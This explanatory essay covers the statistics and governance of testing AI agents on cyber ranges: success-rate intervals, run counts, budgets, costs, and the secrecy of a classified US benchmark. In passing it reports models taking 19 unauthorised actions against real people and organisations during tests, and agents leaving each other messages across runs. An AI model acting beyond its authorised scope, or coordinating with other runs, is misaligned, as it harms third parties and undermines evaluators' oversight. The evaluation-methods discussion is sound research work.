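Suppose an AI agent joins the red team at a live exercise and takes over one blue team's network. This proves that the agent can do so under those conditions, but a single exercise gives very little evidence of how often it would succeed.

### Why an exercise counts as one observation

Suppose the organisers invite an updated version of the agent the next year, and the defenders remove it from the network within an hour. The update may have made the agent worse, but the blue team also has new members, some of whom have studied recordings of last year's attack. The organisers have also written a new scenario, as they do for Locked Shields every year, and rebuilt the network to fit it. Because these things all changed together, nobody can tell which of them caused the different result, a problem statisticians call confounding.

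Conditions also change during the exercise. By the second day, the defenders know their network better and have blocked some of the routes that worked on the first day. The human attackers adjust their plans in response. The agent's fifth attempt is not a repeat of its first, because it depends on what everyone learned from the previous four.

The 16 blue teams in Locked Shields provide 16 observations about defenders, since each faces roughly the same attack, but far less evidence about the attacker. If the teams' shared network design includes a weak mail server, an agent might break into all 16 copies through that server but fail on any network without it.

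A contest with many challenges has a similar limit. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges in an event run by the training company Hack The Box. They performed about as well as the 403 human teams, a useful baseline, but the human teams did far better on the final multi-step challenges. Because the 20 challenges were all different, the result doesn't show how reliably an agent would solve any one of them if it tried again.

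### The repeated trial

In a repeated trial, testers hold everything constant except the agent's choices. Each run starts from the same clean state with the same budget, and no run can affect another. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed. Results still vary because language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs can diverge at the first command. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) warns that a single run can depend on one lucky path.

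The observed success rate is only an estimate of the true rate, which is the share the agent would achieve over an unlimited number of runs. A 95 per cent Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten runs, the middle of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384, or about 0.36. The part after the ± sign, divided by the same 1.384, is about 0.25, so the interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. A simpler textbook formula leaves out the *z*² terms, but it fails on small samples. For one success in one attempt, it gives a range of 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that a single run leaves no uncertainty.

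| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 in 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 60 in 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

The agent that took over a network at the exercise, shown in the top row, might succeed every time or about one time in five.

An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. Comparing the two rates directly is a better test of whether they differ than checking whether their intervals overlap, which they do heavily. If two equally good agents made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times between them, the split would be 6 to 3 or wider in about 37 per cent of cases. The scores therefore don't show that the newer version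 was better on this range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the newer version also completed the industrial range that had stopped its predecessor, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is other evidence that it was better.

Smaller differences mean even less. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, while the later Help Net Security article reports 3 of 10. Chance could easily produce a difference of one success in ten.

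Counting the steps an agent completes gives testers more information than counting only full takeovers. Mythos Preview achieved a takeover in 3 of 10 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none of 10, but that difference could easily be luck, since two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about 21 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview also completed an average of 22 steps to Opus 4.6's 16, which is further evidence of a difference. However, the 32 steps in a run aren't 32 independent observations, because an agent that gets stuck at step 9 usually can't attempt step 20.

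### How many runs are enough?

To separate two agents with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, testers can estimate the number of runs each agent needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equal agents to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If the true rates are 30 and 60 per cent, each agent needs about 40 runs. With ten runs each, the test would detect that difference less than a third of the time. Separating 30 from 40 per cent would take more than 350 runs per agent.

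When every run fails, testers can use the "rule of three" to estimate the highest success rate that still fits the result. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a *p* of roughly 3 ÷ n. After 100 failures in a row, the true rate is probably below 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row.

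The rule is too crude for very small samples, where testers should solve the equation exactly. AISI gave four of the models in its April comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five runs each at the full budget on The Last Ones. None of these models took over the network, but a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would fail all five runs about one time in twenty.

A few runs are enough to show a large difference between two models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, which puts its true success rate at 76 per cent or more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If it also had 12 attempts, its true rate is probably below 22 per cent, so another hundred runs would add little evidence about which model is better at this task.

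UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool the institute has released that decides during a test when to stop. It ends the test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise continues to the planned limit. This saves trials because some agents need fewer runs than others for the same precision. For a Wilson interval no more than 20 percentage points wide, testers need 16 runs of an agent that always succeeds, but 93 of one that succeeds half the time. In UK AISI's experiments, the tool saved between 57 and 97 per cent of planned trials. Those experiments used public benchmarks of questions and writing tasks, so the saving on a range might be smaller.

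A tester who stops at the first success will, on average, report a success rate of about 26 per cent for an agent whose true rate is 10 per cent, because a lucky early success ends the test before later failures can lower the rate. UK AISI's tool avoids this bias by basing the decision to stop on the precision of the estimate. It also requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1 per cent, since one rare success may be the most important finding.

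### A success rate depends on the budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the compute limit changes both agents' measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, for example, but UK AISI said the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

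METR (2026) considers a score at one fixed budget sufficient when agents soon stop improving, but less useful when they keep improving at high spending. A lower budget can still be better for comparing two strong agents. For example, the two Astra models have indistinguishable success rates on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. With a 24-hour limit, at least six of its 11 successes would have become failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would still have succeeded. Testers could record when each run reached the goal, then calculate the success rate at every shorter budget. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

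### What repetition costs

Runs are cheap once the range exists. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model fees. At that price, 40 runs cost about $6,700 and 100 runs about $16,800. These totals are rough because run times vary. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. A few very long runs could raise the total.

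A run of 100 million tokens on one of UK AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A hundred runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro would therefore cost about $120.

Time is a bigger constraint than model fees. At 15.4 hours each, 40 runs on one copy of the network would take almost 26 days. With twenty copies, they would take two rounds, or about 31 hours plus resets. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Twelve runs at the median time would take nearly eight days one after another, so the institute must have run several at once.

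Model fees don't include the cost of servers and staff. Analysts also have to check what the agents did, and at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 73.1 million tokens per run, 100 runs would process 7.3 billion tokens, far too many for people to read. The largest expense may be the range itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that Zero Energy took five months of work and that two models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. If that work cost $300,000 (an invented figure), it would add $3,000 per run over 100 runs, or $300 per run over 1,000. Infobae reports that UK AISI fears models may overtake new ranges before it finishes building them, which would leave fewer useful runs over which to spread the cost.

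Every repetition of a live exercise takes up its participants' time again. Locked Shields 2026 involved more than 4,000 participants over two days, or more than 8,000 person-days, not counting the rehearsal and months of preparation. Even the Royal Military College of Canada's small exercise, with about 18 people, would need about 720 person-days for 40 one-day repetitions. The US National Cyber Range spent an average of about $340,000 per event in fiscal 2016, enough to cover the model fees for about 2,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

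### What more runs cannot fix

A hundred runs on one network measure how well the agent attacks that network, but may reveal little about how well it would attack others. Competitors in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, for example, performed well on the contest's own simplified programs, but *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that their methods did not generalise to varied software and networks.

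Current models' scores also depend heavily on the target. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent on the network attack simulations in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, but never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on those simulations, but Irregular found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

Suppose an agent's true success rate averages 50 per cent across all company networks, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between networks. A laboratory that does 100 runs on one randomly chosen network will typically miss the average by about 21 points. Doing 1,000 runs on that network reduces the typical error only to 20 points, because nearly all of the error comes from the choice of network. Splitting the original 100 runs evenly across ten randomly chosen networks reduces it to about 8 points, but makes the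 result for each network much less precise.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) makes this kind of test easier by providing several networks in one open package, with tools to run agents and check their results automatically. It has eight ranges that resemble company networks, with 156 internal machines, plus 15 web applications for testing break-ins from outside. Like any public test, it may end up in later models' training data.

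More runs also can't reveal a fault that affects all of them equally. The misconfigured router on Zero Energy gave both Astra models the same advantage, so all 23 of their successes share that flaw. The Wilson interval reflects only random variation between runs. If the router had made the task trivial, the interval would have been just as narrow and just as misleading about an outside attacker.

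Some faults affect a whole batch of runs. If 20 runs share an overloaded server, they may all be slow and fail. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a batch and ρ is the correlation between two runs in it. With 200 runs in batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the trial provides about as much information as 69 independent runs. The correlation could be much higher if agents leave each other messages, as they did at OpenAI.

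Testers also need a rule for whether to count interrupted runs. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy gives 11 successes in 11 and an interval of 74 to 100 per cent, while counting it as a failure gives 11 in 12 and an interval of 65 to 99 per cent. Leaving it out is fair because the cause was unrelated to the test, but testers should write the rule before they see which runs it would exclude. Otherwise they may be quicker to exclude a failed run because of an equipment fault than a successful one.

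### What live exercises do better

Repeated trials usually leave out human defenders, who may matter more than any of these statistical details. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people in offensive operations for the research organisation RAND. Their report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, concludes that assessments probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests cost more, are harder to build and depend on the defenders' skill. Even a precise success rate from many runs on an undefended network can't replace a test against people.

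Defenders in an exercise also have to make decisions with incomplete information. If they disconnect the payroll server on payday, they may stop an intruder, or they may only prevent staff from being paid. They have to explain the choice to a commander, and perhaps to a lawyer, while the attack continues. A trial could repeat the technical part of this situation 100 times, but the human defenders would recognise the attack after the first few.

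A single exercise can also expose outcomes that the designers of repeated trials did not think to count. A test that scored only whether an agent reached a control computer would miss a power shortage that spread to neighbouring teams, as could happen at Locked Shields. Physical equipment can also behave in ways designers did not expect, because a real pump can jam or restart in the wrong state.

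One successful intrusion is enough to disprove the claim that a network is impenetrable, and one missed alarm reveals a weakness that a commander should fix. But a single exercise can't reliably show how often intruders succeed or defenders miss alarms.

### Combining the two

A laboratory could add scripted staff to a saved exercise network, run each agent 40 times, and compare the results with the records of the human attackers. No published test seems to have done this with a frontier model on an archived national exercise network.

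Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues come closest, with attacks on military-style scenarios from a commercial supplier. They ran the same scenarios with and without an AI defender, which isolates the defender's effect much better than comparing two different exercises. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster, so it would have ranked first in a test that scored only detection speed. But it locked itself out and failed to change stolen passwords, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

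An AI defender can start every run without memory of the last, which human defenders can't do. But it may miss things that people would notice and overreact to things they would ignore, so it is a less certain substitute for them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used early sessions both to attack scenarios and to choose how to organise the attacking agents. It would be cleaner to choose the attacker's setup on practice networks, then keep it fixed during the trial.

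Design of experiments, a statistical method that defence testers use to plan trials, can test several changes together. Suppose a laboratory wants to measure the effects of an AI defender, a weak administrator password and a budget of 24 hours instead of 8. There are eight combinations, and ten runs of each make 80 runs. Each change is present in 40 runs and absent from the other 40. Testing one change at a time, with 40 runs for each change and 40 for the original setup, would take 160 runs.

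The combined design can also show whether the weak password matters less when a defender is present, although that comparison uses smaller groups and is less precise. The laboratory should run the 80 attempts in random order so that if a server slows down during the week, it affects all the combinations instead of only the last one.

A live exercise can borrow some of these ideas. For example, the organisers of an event with 16 blue teams could compare two attacking agents by randomly assigning eight teams to each. If one agent broke into six of its eight networks and the other into two, the difference could still be due to chance, because equally good agents would produce a split at least that wide about 13 per cent of the time.

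An exercise would be more informative if every team faced both agents, because a strong team would then make the task harder for both. Eight teams might stop only the second agent while none stopped only the first. If the agents were equally capable, a split that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Half the teams should face each agent first, because defenders learn from the first attack. Staff would also have to restore the networks to a clean state before the second agent's turn. At Locked Shields 2026, staff restored the physical power equipment overnight, so a two-day exercise could give each agent one day.

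## Can outsiders check results from classified ranges?

Readers can learn little from a success rate without the number of runs, the agent's budget and a list of known faults. An agency that tests on a classified range may publish none of these. The problem became more pressing in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking ability.

### What a range keeps secret

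Suppose the toy office is a faithful copy of a real army supply office, and an AI agent takes it over in 12 of 20 runs. The army might classify the network because it shows which software the real office runs and how its machines connect. It might classify the attack tools because an enemy who saw them could prepare for them. Any flaw the agent finds also exists in the real office until someone fixes it there. Even the score alone is sensitive, because an enemy would learn from it that the office is worth attacking.

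A test on a fictional company has less to protect, because the company has no real employees and anyone can buy its software. The main secrets are the tasks and any previously unknown flaws the agent discovers in commercial products.

Unclassified results can also stay private. On the National Cyber Range (NCR), event data belong to the customer, and the range releases them only with the customer's approval. This suits a weapon programme, which might avoid the range if its weaknesses could appear in a public report. In an AI test, a developer that paid for the test could keep a worrying result from the public, while a government customer could keep the developer from seeing its own model's transcripts. The developer and the government should agree on who may release what before the first run, when neither knows the results.

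### What Executive Order 14409 says

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others.

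The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Some press accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe this as 30 days before public release, but trusted partners may receive a model well before the public does. Under the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence.

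Under the executive order, developers and researchers receive the assessments only "as appropriate". The order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, take this to mean that the director decides which models are covered, whereas the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) takes it to mean that the director controls whether the assessments are shared. On either reading, a developer has no right to see its own result. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that a company can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label, which rests on a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

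The order doesn't say whether the benchmark uses a range. It could consist of attacks on single programs or written questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources. The choice of test could change the outcome, since a model like Kimi K3 might cross a threshold based on a company network but not one based on browser attacks.

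### What came out after the deadline

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so observers had expected to see details. The official said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Staff reviewed the framework with companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

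Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, although Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Chinese open-weight models are the ones that worry Washington most. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Only investigators with permission to read those logs could later use them to help find out what happened.

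The White House had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). No public source appears to give the benchmark's tasks, its threshold, any model's score or a list of the models it covers.

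CAISI, the civilian testing centre, may also be publishing less. In June, reports emerged that the administration had told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. CAISI and UK AISI still published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so this doesn't show whether CAISI can still publish an unwelcome result about an American one.

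### The argument over secrecy

A published test is easy to cheat on, because a model may have seen the answers in training. If the threshold were also published, a developer who knew that a 30 per cent success rate made a model "covered" might be tempted to submit a version tuned to reach only 25 per cent.

Publishing detailed offensive benchmarks could also help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Hickok (2026) criticizes the executive order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classification keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

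These are good reasons to hide the tasks but weaker reasons to hide everything else. Disclosing that each agent gets 20 runs and starts with one employee's password doesn't reveal the password or the route. The threshold is a harder case because developers might tune their agents to it. But if they don't know the threshold, they can't tell whether the NSA has applied it consistently.

Hickok compares the benchmark with drug approval and vehicle safety, where governments publish at least some of their criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually review the records. An opinion piece in Semafor replies that AI is closer to aviation in the 1920s, and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It describes the framework mainly as a way to give the government a head start on new offensive capabilities, which officials would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable argument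 for keeping the models' capabilities secret, but a weak one for hiding how well the test works, since a new method is more likely to contain mistakes that outsiders could find.

UK AISI disclosed that a router on its Zero Energy range was misconfigured, so readers know how to interpret the score. On a classified range, the same fault could push a model over the threshold without anyone outside knowing why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

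Under the order, the director must consult several other agencies, whose staff might well notice a technical fault. They would offer less protection against political pressure, because they all work for the same administration. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines officials secretly approving one company's model while holding back a competitor's. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but the objection isn't confined to the president's opponents. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also criticises the "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework".

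A wrong score could be expensive for a developer. Forlini reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. The controls show what the government can do to a model it considers dangerous, though they came well before the benchmark's August deadline and so are not evidence that the benchmark was faulty. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Congress could still demand answers, and several senators have written to the administration asking for them.

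### What UK AISI publishes and withholds

UK AISI has shown that an agency can publish a lot about a test without giving it away. For Zero Energy, it reported the number of runs and successes, the protections it had switched off and the router fault. According to Nolan, it has also disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that models took against real people and organisations during other tests in July (17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol), which an agency worried about its reputation could have left out.

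However, the institute does not appear to have released the machine images or complete transcripts for Zero Energy or The Last Ones. Outsiders therefore can't run another agent on either network, measure how much the router fault helped, or confirm that every counted success was a real break-in. They can check the institute's arithmetic and reasoning but have to trust its measurements. Like the NSA, the institute runs its own tests and decides what to report, but unlike the NSA's, its reports contain enough detail for readers to dispute its conclusions.

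### Ways to check a secret test

Cleared outside reviewers could inspect the range itself. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with government agencies still making the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. They could read the logs, repeat some runs and find faults such as a misconfigured router. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are more independent of the developers than of the agency they would be checking. The public would also have to trust their findings. The reviewers should at least publish how many runs they repeated and whether the results agreed.

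Reviewers also need time. Rosen and O'Brien include a colleague's warning that outside evaluators working with AI companies have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time available. A review of the NSA's test would have to fit into the same 30 days as the test, or come after the decision.

Six AI companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' models, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but the published milestones do not include any audit of the NSA.

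An agency could also publish its method and keep only the tasks secret. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in July NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on data withheld from developers. A range could publish the starting position, budget, number of runs and scoring rule. Outsiders would then notice a weak design, such as only five runs per model, but not a faulty switch. Before testing begins, the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the disk images, so that anyone who later gained access to the images could confirm that nobody had altered them to suit the result.

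Reporting results in bands reveals less than reporting exact scores. An agency might say only whether a model succeeded in under 20 per cent of runs, 20 to 59 per cent, or 60 per cent or more. But chance can easily move a model from one band to another. In a test of 20 runs, a model with a true success rate of exactly 60 per cent would fall below the top band about 40 per cent of the time. Bands are therefore misleading unless the agency also publishes the number of runs.

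Bands also leave outsiders with little to check. In December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Without those names, a cryptographer could not test the conclusion, though a bank could still use it to plan upgrades.

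Releasing everything after a delay works best for ranges that soon become too easy. A classified range that models solved as quickly as they solved Zero Energy might be of little use as a secret test within a year, and the agency could publish it once vendors had repaired any flaws the agents found. A copy of a military network might have to stay secret for as long as the real one is in use. With a delay, outsiders find errors only after the government has acted on them, though officials may be more careful if they know the records will come out. The agency should set the release date in advance so that officials can't keep postponing an embarrassing release.

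Another option is an unclassified twin, a second range of similar difficulty that contains no military systems. The agency would run every agent on both ranges and publish the twin's results in full. Suppose four agents take over the twin in 2, 5, 11 and 17 of 20 runs, and the agency reports that they ranked in the same order on the classified range. Other laboratories could repeat the unclassified test and would then have some reason to believe the classified result. This evidence is indirect, and a matching order would not rule out a fault like the open router, which could raise every score on the classified range without changing the order. Developers could also train their agents on the twin once it was public, so the agency would have to replace it regularly. The NCR's MILS partitions could host both ranges on the same equipment, but designing the twin could still take months.

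An allied institute such as UK AISI could repeat the test outside the US government. It could build its own copy of the classified network, run the same agent and publish only whether the two success rates agreed. If it used the American disk images and router settings, it would copy any faults in them too, so its staff should inspect the network before testing. A close ally might also be reluctant to contradict the NSA in public.

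The British testers would need the model as well as the network. According to Axios, it was unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. Conner lists a related question as still open in October: whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with those governments. Some sharing evidently continued, since UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off in November. But if developers could share a model only after its release, an allied institute would find any error too late to affect the decision.
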